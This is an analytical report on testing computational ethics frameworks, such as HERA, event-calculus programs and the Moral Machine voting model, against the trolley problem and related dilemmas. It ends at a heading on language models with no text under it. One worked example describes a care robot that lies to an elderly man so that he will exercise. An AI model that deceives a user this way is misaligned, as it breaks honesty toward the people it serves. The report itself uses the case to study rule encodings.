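# Testing a computational ethics framework with the trolley problem, the prisoner's dilemma, the veil of ignorance and the experience machine

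## How philosophical thought experiments became tests for machines

Machine ethics is the part of computer science that tries to build ethical decision-making into computers, robots and other automated systems. Its researchers have often borrowed their test cases from moral philosophy. A researcher writes a program meant to reason about right and wrong, gives it a famous thought experiment, and compares its answer with the one that philosophers, or most people, give. The program passes if the two answers agree. But philosophers invented these cases for other purposes, and they are often awkward to use as tests.

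Four cases show the range:

- The trolley problem: a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one.
- The prisoner's dilemma: two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.
- The veil of ignorance: people choose the basic principles of justice for their society without knowing what position or talents they will have in it.
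- The experience machine: a person may plug into a device that supplies any experiences they like for the rest of their life, none of them real.

### From scenario to conclusion

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) note in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, a paper for computing researchers, that philosophers have not agreed on one definition of a thought experiment. Here the term means an imagined case used to draw out a judgement that bears on a theory. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, divides the procedure into three steps. The first is a scenario with a question. In the second, the person running the experiment thinks the scenario through and reaches a result. In the third, they draw a conclusion about a target, usually a moral principle or theory.

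In the trolley case, the question is whether the driver may steer onto the other track. If the answer is yes, a philosopher might conclude that the number of people at risk matters morally, but that conclusion also requires assuming that steering is permissible because of the difference in numbers. Someone else can accept the same answer and use it in a different argument.

A machine test keeps the thought experiment's scenario and question, but the machine supplies the answer. The tester now wants to conclude something about the machine, for instance that it reasons well about harm. That conclusion also requires the extra assumption that whatever produced the right answer in this scenario would produce right answers elsewhere.

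A verdict is the answer someone gives to a case. Many verdicts, but not all, are intuitions, meaning judgements that nobody has inferred from a moral theory. A philosopher who believes in a strict ban on killing may infer from it that the driver must not steer, and accept that verdict while still feeling inclined towards the opposite one. Brun places this in the context of reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by revising principles and case judgements against each other until the two agree. On that view, when a verdict clashes with a theory, at least one of them has to change, and it may be the verdict.

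A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring answers. The rule usually relies on an answer key, a list of the verdicts that count as correct. A system that gives a different verdict from the key loses the point, however good its reasons.

The veil of ignorance fits this pattern least well. Brun classes John Rawls's version, the "original position", as a thought experiment with a role in one particular theory, where it models fair conditions for choosing principles of justice. Rawls did not offer it as a standard example for eliciting a verdict, so a tester has to decide whether the machine should answer the case or use it as a procedure.

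### Three families of theory, four kinds of system

Most of the theories involved belong to three families. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest overall well-being. Deontologists judge an action by whether it respects certain rules, duties or rights, so an action can be wrong even when it has the best results. Contractualists look for principles that people would agree to, or could not reasonably reject, under fair conditions. Surveys of machine ethics tend to list virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, as the third family, but this report includes contractualism instead because the veil of ignorance belongs to that tradition.

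A computational ethics framework is a system that takes a description of a situation and returns a moral judgement or choice. This definition follows *Computational ethics*, in which Awad, Levine and colleagues call for ethical theories to be stated as algorithms that turn a specific input into a precise output. Their example of kidney donation shows why precision is hard. The instruction "match as many patients as possible" can be incomplete, because several allocations may reach the same maximum while giving the kidneys to different people. The program then needs another rule to choose among them, and whoever writes that rule is making a moral decision.

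Such frameworks come in four main kinds. In a logic-based system, programmers write moral principles as formulas, and an automated reasoner works out which actions the formulas permit. One example is HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), which represents actions and their consequences as a causal graph and checks the graph against several principles, one at a time.

Calculation-based systems, such as Jeremy from 2005, attach numbers to outcomes. For each available action, the user enters a rough estimate of how much pleasure or displeasure each affected person would experience and how likely that is. Jeremy then returns the action with the greatest net pleasure.

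Other systems learn from human answers. Delphi, a neural network from 2021, was trained on a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations. Language models, the fourth kind, are neural networks that learn from text and answer questions in words. Their makers mostly did not set out to build moral reasoners, but people increasingly ask the models for moral advice. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore think it is important to know what tests of the models' moral reasoning measure.

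### Checking the program and checking the theory

The question "does the system get ethics right?" can mean two things. Verification checks whether a system correctly carries out the theory its designers gave it. Validation checks whether the theory or system gives morally right or acceptable answers.

Alan Winfield and colleagues built a small robot that simulates the results of its possible actions and steps in to keep a "human" (played by another robot) from falling into a hole. Its rule was based on Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Louise Dennis and colleagues then applied model checking, a technique that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a modelled system. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that one property they tested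 was that the robot selects an action it predicts will end with the human in the hole only if it predicts the same ending for every other action.

Model checking provides strong verification, but only of what the robot predicts. It does not test the first law itself, so it cannot settle whether a robot should block an adult who has decided to take the risk, or whom it should save when two people are walking towards the hole and it can reach only one.

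Kierans and colleagues make a related distinction in evaluating language models. In what they call the value problem, a system must predict *P(j | q, π)*, the distribution of judgements *j* that a population *π* would give to a moral question *q*. In the norm problem, the system is given a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, and must produce a judgement *j* with a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of *q*. A model can match the population's judgements without a valid derivation, or apply a theory faithfully and reach a judgement the population rejects.

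The norm problem is close to verification. The value problem differs from validation because a population can be wrong, though the two are easy to confuse.

Judging which option is right also differs from choosing an option and acting on it. MedEthEx, a 2006 program built around principles of medical ethics, only judged. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save their life, it could advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, but the nurse was free to ignore the advice. Winfield's robot made choices, because it carried them out by moving. Brun argues that the result of a thought experiment is always a judgement that someone expresses, never one merely revealed in action, since the scenario need not be real. So a system's verdict on the trolley problem is evidence of what it would say, but only indirect evidence of what it would do at the switch.

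### Dilemmas as benchmarks

The explicit proposal to use dilemmas as benchmarks came from a group of master's students at the University of Bergen and their supervisors, in *Cake, death, and trolleys* (Bjørgen, Madsen et al., 2018). They started from the problem that engineers can compare two autonomous systems on speed or efficiency, but have no such measure of how ethical a system is and no direct way to rank the ethical theories behind it. Since philosophers had long used dilemmas to expose the failures of particular theories, dilemmas could perhaps do something similar for machines.

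They sorted the candidates into three kinds and found dilemmas from moral philosophy, including the trolley problem, "less interesting" for benchmarking. These dilemmas are used to compare ethical theories, which nobody expects a deployed system to do, because its developers choose a theory beforehand or it learns from data which options are ethical. A trolley problem would also be no easier for a machine than for a person.

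They preferred what they called common sense dilemmas, which are trivial for people but not for machines. In the standard example, from Stuart Armstrong, a system must choose between baking its user a cake and killing the user. A machine that has learned nothing about such choices would treat the two options as morally equal, so the case tests basic ethical competence.

The other kind of dilemma Bjørgen and colleagues favoured arises only when the decision-maker is artificial. Suppose a lorry can take control from its driver whenever people stand in its path, so that terrorists cannot use it as a weapon. Then anyone who wants to hijack it need only stand in front of it. How the lorry's software handles this, and which facts it takes into account, would give outsiders some idea of the system's values even if they never see its code. In their conclusion, Bjørgen and colleagues soften the ranking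 and allow that philosophical dilemmas can also demonstrate advanced ability.

They also built a prototype of a public, searchable repository. As a worked example, they encoded the Tunnel dilemma, a case from Jason Millar. An autonomous car carrying a passenger, Sarah, is nearing a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car cannot stop in time, so it can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah. The encoding gives each action eight yes-or-no features, loosely based on W. D. Ross's list of moral duties. They are, in order: harm to the owner or user, harm to a person, harm to an animal, harm to property, letting outside factors cause harm, violating autonomy, violating truthfulness, and violating privacy.

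| Action | Features |
|---|---|
| Drive straight | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Swerve | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

Both rows have a 1 for autonomy because the car takes the decision out of Sarah's hands either way.

Bjørgen and colleagues leave the choice between the rows to the system's ethical theory, and the result depends on how that theory weighs the features. A program that counted the ones and chose the lower total would get two for driving straight and three for swerving. It would run over the child because of damage to property, since the two actions tie without that feature. If harm to a person weighs more than twice as much as each of the other features, the car swerves. These weights are free parameters, which the designer can set to produce the desired verdict.

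The repository's entries had fields for the dilemma's text, logical form, features and available actions, among others, but no field for the right answer. The prototype is therefore a collection of test items without the scoring rule that a benchmark also needs. The right answer is easy to supply for the cake or death dilemma, but not for the tunnel dilemma.

Two years later, Nallur (2020) found in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that simulating dilemmas was the most popular way to evaluate an ethical machine, and that the trolley problem was the most popular dilemma. Bjørgen and colleagues had thought this type of case the least useful. The other three dilemmas in common use were cake or death, a "burning room" case about whether a robot should sacrifice itself to rescue an object its owner may value, and a case about a healthcare robot that lies to get a patient to exercise. Nallur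 also briefly mentions the prisoner's dilemma and cites Bjørgen and colleagues for it, although it does not appear in their paper.

Nallur attributes the use of dilemmas mostly to engineering culture and cost. Careful experiments with real robots are expensive, computer scientists feel a need for objective measures, and dilemmas offer a "neutral" and "objective" test (the quotation marks are Nallur's) whatever theory or technique the machine uses. He acknowledges the objection that dilemmas may be the wrong instrument altogether, but expects their use to continue for lack of an alternative.

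He also says openly that if a program resolves the dilemma in a particular way, its makers consider it a successful implementation of ethics. This inference treats verification and validation as the same thing. A utilitarian program that steers the trolley towards the one worker does what utilitarianism requires. The same program will recommend that a surgeon cut up one healthy person for organs that would save five, which is just as faithful to the theory but much harder to call a success.

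Nallur compared ten implementations in detail. Three had been evaluated with human users, five in simulation, and four in neither way.

### How researchers evaluate systems now

In the most recent broad survey of the field, Zhong and colleagues found no standard metric or generally accepted method of evaluation, and many researchers make up their own criteria. Nearly half of the papers they examined on "top-down" systems, which start from a stated theory or set of rules, contain no evaluation, though some of these work through an example instead. Shared resources such as the Bergen repository exist, but many are not yet widely used.

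When researchers do evaluate a system, the standard they use tends to depend on how they built it. Those who started from a theory usually check whether the system conforms to it, by experiment or formal proof, while those who trained the system on examples usually compare its answers with people's. Both approaches are reasonable, but neither validates the system, since the first only verifies that it follows the theory and the second only measures how closely its answers match those of a population.

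Language models have led researchers to test machine ethics with large sets of short, labelled written cases. Researchers tested Delphi on one of these, ETHICS, a benchmark from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes the format as label prediction over short vignettes and warns that models can exploit surface cues in the wording. According to *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026), a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 evaluations found that the vast majority use prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. The trolley problem is a clear example because it mentions little beyond the five people, the one person and the switch, so answering it does not show that a system could pick out the relevant facts in a messier situation.

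It is also difficult to write an answer key for hard cases. ETHICS kept only scenarios with a clear answer and removed those on which its human annotators disagreed too much, which gave it an answer key but excluded dilemmas. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of introspection in language models, needed controversial dilemmas, so it had a panel of three language models rate each machine-written dilemma and kept only those that split the panel. That left it without a key for scoring answers.

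## The trolley problem in systems built from explicit rules

A program that always saves the larger number of people will give the usual verdict on the trolley driver, so that case alone is a weak test. The philosophical problem comes from comparing it with a second case that has the same numbers but the opposite verdict. Several research groups have tested hand-written moral rules on such pairs, usually the doctrine of double effect.

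### Foot's driver and Thomson's variants

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) paired the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, but the judge can save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver and the judge can each save five people by killing one. Yet Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, while most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the man.

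The doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect but not as a means, offers an explanation. The driver's plan would work just as well if the worker on the side track survived, but the judge's plan requires the man's death. If the hanging failed, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

Machine ethicists cite Foot's paper for the doctrine, although Foot argues against it there. In one of her counterexamples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong. Foot's explanation is that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone either way and should do the least injury, whereas the judge would injure one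 person in order to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander, who would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. On Foot's explanation he may not kill the one to save them, but the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that he may. Three cases from her paper have become standard:

- Switch: the driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five.
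- Footbridge: the bystander is on a bridge over the track, beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing him off will kill him and save the five.
- Loop: this is Switch with extra track, so that the side track curves back round to the five. The one person on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Without him there, it would come round and kill the five anyway.

Thomson judged that the bystander may act in Switch and Loop but not in Footbridge. In surveys, the public broadly agrees with her about Switch and Footbridge.

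Loop challenges the most natural account of the other two cases, that the bystander uses the man on the bridge but not the person on the side track. Thomson proposed a test on which an agent uses someone only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person ceased to exist just before the agent acted. The man on the bridge meets this condition and the person in Switch does not. But the person in Loop meets it too, and Thomson could not believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference.

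Judith Jarvis Thomson's account appeals to rights. The bystander in Switch redirects a threat from five people to one, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. The agent in Footbridge also redirects the threat, but by shoving a man off a bridge, which would infringe his rights even if he came to no harm. The programmers used the doctrine of double effect instead.

### Conditions a program can check

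Their versions of the doctrine differ in detail, but they share most of the following conditions:

1. The act is good or neutral in itself.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect.
3. The bad effect is not a means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is large enough to justify the bad one.

To check all four conditions, a program needs a moral label for the act, a record of the agent's intentions, a model of what causes what, and a way of weighing effects. Someone has to supply each of these or write rules for deriving it. The third condition is the hardest to check because the programmer has to define "means" in terms a computer can test.

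### Causal models in HERA

HERA uses a counterfactual test. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe each situation with a "causal agency model". The model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, and an equation for each consequence determines whether it is true or false, given the actions and the other consequences. The modeller also assigns whole-number utilities to actions and consequences and lists what the agent intends by each action. All of this must be written by hand, which Lindner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

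HERA uses the model to derive what follows from each action and what caused what. One thing counts as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. HERA's utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility. Its double-effect principle requires the agent to intend something good, in addition to the four conditions above. This principle forbids any action in which a consequence with negative utility causes one with positive utility.

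Lindner and colleagues ran Switch and two other cases, but not Footbridge or Loop. In the Boat case, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest of them into the sea. The model has three equations:

- The boat sinks if the crew does not throw him overboard.
- He dies if the crew throws him overboard or the boat sinks.
- The other three die if the boat sinks.

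Surprisingly, HERA's double-effect principle permits throwing the man overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that he would have died anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death.

Foot had discussed a similar case, in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave. Unless the people behind him blast him out with dynamite, they will all drown, including him. She thought that blasting him out was permissible, and that a ban on ever directly intending an innocent person's death must be mistaken because it would forbid even this. HERA's verdict therefore matches Foot's, but it rests on a laxer doctrine than the one she was criticising. The laxness comes from HERA's definition of a cause, so checking the program against its own definitions would not reveal it.

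In the other case, a care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The double-effect principle forbids the lie because his false belief, which has utility −1, is a means to his health, which has utility +5. Lindner and colleagues also encode the case with the −1 attached to the act of lying instead of to the false belief. The lie is still forbidden, but because it fails the first condition rather than the one about means.

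### Deriving what prevents what

An earlier trolley program, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, separated Switch from Footbridge much more directly. According to *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), the programmers labelled pushing as an intentional killing and switching as an unintentional one, then added a rule against intentional killing. This gives the expected verdicts, but only because the programmers had already decided which killing was intentional. Berreby and colleagues wanted a program that could work this out from morally neutral facts.

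They used the event calculus, a logic for tracking which facts hold at each moment and which events change them. They entered the starting positions by hand: the train at section 0 of the main track, five people at section 4, one person at section 3 of the side track, and one on the bridge. They also entered what each event requires and what it changes. For example, a crash requires the train and some people to be on the same section of track, and it kills the people and stops the train.

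The program derives the consequences of each action. If the agent throws the switch, the train runs along the side track and hits the one person at time 4, and the program infers that the switch prevented the crash with the five. If the agent pushes the man, he lands on section 2 and the train hits him at time 2, and the program infers that this crash prevented the crash with the five. A single rule distinguishes the two cases. It forbids an action that leads to an undesirable event if that event itself prevents another undesirable event, so it rules out pushing the man but not throwing the switch.

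This improves on labelling each killing by hand, but some moral inputs remain. The programmers write a list of rights, and an event is undesirable if it takes away something on that list. They weigh effects by the number of people affected, so swapping the numbers on the two tracks makes throwing the switch impermissible. Berreby and colleagues also treat pushing as neutral in itself, unlike stealing or lying, though they argue that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong. The program keeps no separate record of intentions because they equate using something as a means with intending it.

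Berreby and colleagues did not run Loop, the case in which the side track curves back to the five. In that case, hitting the one person would stop a train that would otherwise reach the five, so the same rule ought to forbid throwing the switch. They mention the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for cases that double effect handles badly, but leave it for future work.

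### Deleting a person from the premises

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, represent intentions, along with knowledge, belief and obligation. Their program combines a theorem prover with an event-calculus simulation. It checks that the action is not forbidden, that its net utility exceeds a threshold, that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and that no bad effect is a means to a good one. They state a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but leave it out of the program because it is hard to compute.

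To test whether one person's death is a means to saving the others, their program deletes every premise that mentions that person and checks whether the others would then die. This is very close to Thomson's test of imagining that the person has gone out of existence, which she found too simple because of the Loop case.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect". Their example is hitting a window with a bat. Deleting everything involved in this event deletes the window as well as the bat, so there is no window left to break.

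They ran Switch and Footbridge with two people on the main track instead of five, setting the utility of each death at −1 and the threshold at 0.5. They also wrote in a premise that the agent ought to save both people, and the program derives from it that the agent intends to save them. They say the agent would ideally derive this duty from more basic premises. Switching passes every condition, while pushing fails only the one about means.

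That result makes Loop difficult to accommodate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm to serve as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. Dropping the means condition would therefore permit turning the trolley in Loop. But pushing the man failed only that condition, so dropping it would also permit pushing him. To permit turning the trolley but not pushing the man, someone would have to write into the Footbridge model that the agent intends the man's death, and leave this out of the Loop model.

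Including intentions also limits which systems testers can check for compliance with the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although both have the same options and utilities and make the same choice. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which car complies.

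### Three frameworks and a drone

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) formalized utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and double effect, and compared their results on the same cases. Each framework classes a decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. In Footbridge, pushing the man is acceptable and doing nothing is unacceptable under the utilitarian framework. The deontological framework gives the opposite results because Bonnemains and colleagues labelled pushing "bad" and doing nothing "neutral".

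A machine that followed this version of the doctrine of double effect would have no acceptable option on the bridge. It could not push the man, because pushing is bad in itself and his death would be a means of saving the five. It also could not do nothing, because the deaths of the five are out of proportion to the survival of the one.

The other systems avoid this result by treating inaction differently. In HERA's models, inaction causes nothing, and Lindner and colleagues' table of results marks double effect as not applicable to inaction. Berreby and colleagues' program has to choose between pushing and switching, so doing nothing is not an option.

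Bonnemains and colleagues also devised their own case, about a military drone sent to destroy a missile launcher that is set to target an important ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which will save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, but then the missile will harm the civilians.

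| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how proportionality works |

The utilitarian verdicts require a ranking that puts any fact about people above any fact about goods. Without it, the utilitarian framework cannot compare the options and returns "undetermined" for both. The deontological framework does not favour either decision, because Bonnemains and colleagues labelled both good.

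The uncertain entry in the table comes from the choice of how to compare sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues first decide which single bad facts are proportionate to which single good facts, then consider two criteria for comparing whole sets. The first requires every bad fact to be proportionate to at least one good fact. The second requires every good fact to have at least one bad fact proportionate to it.

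Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier's earlier paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, illustrates the difference with Sam, who steals a candy and then feels guilty and gets punished. Sam considers the candy worth the guilt but not the punishment. The theft therefore fails the first criterion, because of the punishment, and passes the second.

In the drone case, harm to the civilians is assumed to be proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Destroying the launcher passes the first criterion but fails the second, because the drone's survival is a good fact with no bad fact proportionate to it. The second criterion seems to me to misread the doctrine, because under it, adding a good outcome can make an acceptable action unacceptable.

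The rejection of blocking the missile is even stranger. Double effect rules it out because the drone's destruction is a means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about this result and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. The encoding is also open to question. The drone protects the civilians by being in the way, and they would be just as safe if it survived the impact. If the model had recorded the blocking as the means and the destruction as a side effect, the same rule would have accepted the decision.

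### Switch, Footbridge and Loop in one notation

HERA's notation is simple enough to run all three of Thomson's cases by hand. Let *act* stand for throwing the switch or pushing the man, *one* for the death of the one person, and *five* for the deaths of the five. Lindner and colleagues' model of Switch gives *one* a utility of −1 and *five* a utility of −5, with +1 if the one survives and +5 if the five survive. The agent intends to save the five, and the act itself can have utility 0. All of this can stay the same for Footbridge, where only the second equation changes (the sign := means "is true exactly when"):

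| Case | The one dies | The five die |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | *one* := *act* | *five* := not *act* |
| Footbridge | *one* := *act* | *five* := not *one* |

The utility rule assigns the same values in both cases. Acting gives −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent has to act.

Both cases meet the first conditions of the double-effect rule, since the act is neutral, the agent intends something good and nothing bad, and the total of 4 is above zero. The remaining question is whether the one person's death is a means of saving the five. The test is to keep the act in place, set *one* to false, and check whether the five still survive. In Switch they do, because *five* depends only on the act. The death is a side effect, so the rule permits throwing the switch. In Footbridge, setting *one* to false makes *five* true, meaning the five die. The man's death is therefore a cause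 of their survival, and the rule forbids pushing him.

The program can give either verdict on Loop without making a mistake, depending on how someone encodes the case. One encoder reasons that the five survive only because the trolley hits the one person, and writes *five* := not *one*. The model is then identical to Footbridge, so double effect forbids turning the trolley. Another encoder reasons that turning the trolley itself saves the five, and writes *five* := not *act*. That model is identical to Switch, so double effect permits turning the trolley.

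The second encoder has left something out, because without the person on the side track the five would die. But there is a more careful way to reach the same verdict. Add a consequence *hit*, meaning that the person's body stops the trolley, and give it utility 0:

- *hit* := *act*
- *one* := *hit*
- *five* := not *hit*

Setting *one* to false no longer affects the five, since the body stops the trolley whether or not the person dies. The death is a side effect again, so the doctrine of double effect permits turning the trolley.

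But the same three equations also describe Footbridge, where they make pushing the man permissible. Foot anticipated this problem. She imagined the people in the cave pleading that they did not want to kill the fat man, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would have considerable difficulty saying how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of it. Until someone settles that question, someone encoding the doctrine has no agreed way to choose between the models.

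An encoder can still get all three of Thomson's verdicts by using the means equation for Footbridge and one of the other models for Loop. Another way is to use the *hit* equations for both and give pushing a utility of −1, which rules it out as bad in itself. The condition about means then no longer decides any of the three cases. Thomson's account supports giving pushing this value, since it holds that shoving a man infringes his rights and turning a trolley does not. But that is a moral premise, and the research groups disagree about it. Bonnemains and colleagues label pushing bad, while Berreby and colleagues treat it as neutral.

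The verdict can depend even on the utility assigned to survival. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, use the same model of Switch and point out that survival could reasonably have utility 0, because it leaves people no better off than they were. They say that this choice does not affect their findings, which concern the utilitarian principle and another that looks for options better in every respect. But HERA's double-effect principle forbids throwing the switch if saving the five has utility 0, because the agent then intends nothing with positive utility.

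Foot's hospital gas case has the same natural equations as Switch, since the sixth patient dies if the staff make the gas and the other five die if they do not. Any rule that uses only these equations and utilities must therefore give both cases the same verdict, though Foot and Thomson thought them morally different. A programmer could distinguish them by adding a variable for whether the agent redirects an existing threat, but would first have to accept Thomson's view that redirection matters morally.

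These cases work well for verification. If HERA permitted pushing the man under the equation *five* := not *one*, its programmers would know they had a bug, because the doctrine and the model together entail that pushing him is impermissible. Loop is just as useful, since each encoding has a definite right output. But none of these runs can validate the doctrine, because an encoder who knows the expected verdict can choose the model that produces it. Bonnemains and colleagues argue more modestly that formalisation shows more precisely where the subjective choices are. In Loop, most of the moral disagreement is about what the encoder should write after "*five* :=".

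## The trolley problem in systems scored against human answers

Anyone who encodes Loop for a rule-based program has to settle a moral question before the program can run. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by collecting very large numbers of answers to trolley-like cases from the public. They then either turn the answers into a decision rule or use them to score language models.

### The Moral Machine

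Most of this work relies on the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab website. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported its results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), which draws on some 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a session in which a visitor judges 13 dilemmas. In each one, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses which of two groups it will kill. The groups can be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The members of both groups come from 20 character types, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. Some dilemmas isolate one contrast, such as elderly against young people, while others fill both groups at random.

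The researchers estimated the effect of nine attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are obeying the law, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. For each attribute they calculated an "average marginal component effect", the difference the attribute makes to a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. An effect of 0.6 for species means that people choosing between humans and pets saved the humans about 80% of the time and the pets about 20%.

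The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. People also tended to spare those crossing legally and those of higher status. Their preferences for fit people, women, pedestrians and staying in lane were weaker. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young, for instance, was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America.

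All of these dilemmas resemble Switch, in that the car kills one group while avoiding the other and never uses anyone's body to stop a threat. The survey has no cases like Footbridge for comparison, so it provides a great deal of information about whom people would save but almost none about which ways of saving them people would accept.

The quality of the answers is also in doubt. The site works rather like a game, and Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks whether visitors take it seriously and what happens when they get bored. Sivill instead used a smaller laboratory study in which 201 people made a series of such choices while driving a virtual car. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some visitors may be careless or poorly informed, but expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine the answers. That is reasonable for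 random errors, but combining answers does not remove the bias if the game format pushes most visitors in the same direction.

### From votes to a decision rule

Noothigattu and colleagues were the first to use the data to make decisions as well as to study people. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They had about 18 million, from 1.3 million voters.
2. Learn a model of each voter. An option *x* is a list of 23 numbers, mostly counts of each type of character. Voter *i* has a list of 23 weights, *β*ᵢ, and the option's utility to that voter is *β*ᵢ·*x* plus some random noise. The probability that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is then Φ(*β*ᵢ·(*x* − *z*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a utility difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 into 84%. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.
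3. Summarise the voters by averaging their weights into a single list, *β̄*.
4. When a dilemma comes up, choose the option with the highest *β̄*·*x*.

Although the last step looks more like a utility calculation than an election, Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for preferences of this form, a wide range of voting rules would pick the same option as a winner, possibly in a tie. This holds for any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. So nobody needs to decide which of the common voting rules is best.

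But the theorem applies to the averaged model, and averaging can change the result. Suppose two voters each favour option A by 1 unit of utility, and a third favours option B by 3. Under the model, the first two vote for A 84% of the time and the third almost never does, so A gets about 56% of the vote. Yet the average utility difference is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, so the rule selects B. The third voter does not necessarily feel more strongly than the others, because the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone and so gives large weights to a voter who answers very consistently.

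Such reversals seem to be rare. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged rule agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. It is less clear how well the individual models represent the people. The average voter made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In a simulation with only ten features, the learning step picked the right winner in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues could not run this check on the real voters, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a new dilemma. They acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few, and point to later work that reduces the problem by assuming voters' weights come from a common distribution.

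These checks are all verification, since they test whether a fast calculation gives the same result as a slow vote. Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that the system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one.

### What changes when a survey becomes an answer key

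According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine as purely descriptive. Awad, Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, who all worked on the site, also co-wrote the voting proposal. The two projects use the same data for different purposes, and features of the data that were harmless in a survey matter in the voting proposal.

A decision rule that follows the majority does not reflect how much people disagree. If 55% of survey respondents would save one group and 45% the other, the rule saves the first group every time, just as it would if respondents had been unanimous.

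The choice of attributes also matters. The Moral Machine did not ask about race or ethnicity, which limited what the researchers learned about public opinion. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* argues that leaving these attributes out of a decision rule is itself an ethical choice. The resulting values also no longer accurately reflect the culture.

The attributes that the site did include raise the opposite difficulty. Knowing that people tend to save an executive before a homeless person is useful, but a car that followed the averaged weights would act on that preference. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of demographic factors, so a system that obeyed the code would score lower against the human answers. Popular preferences may not be able to make an action right at all, and even someone who thinks they can would have to decide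 which preferences to count.

### How closely language models match the survey

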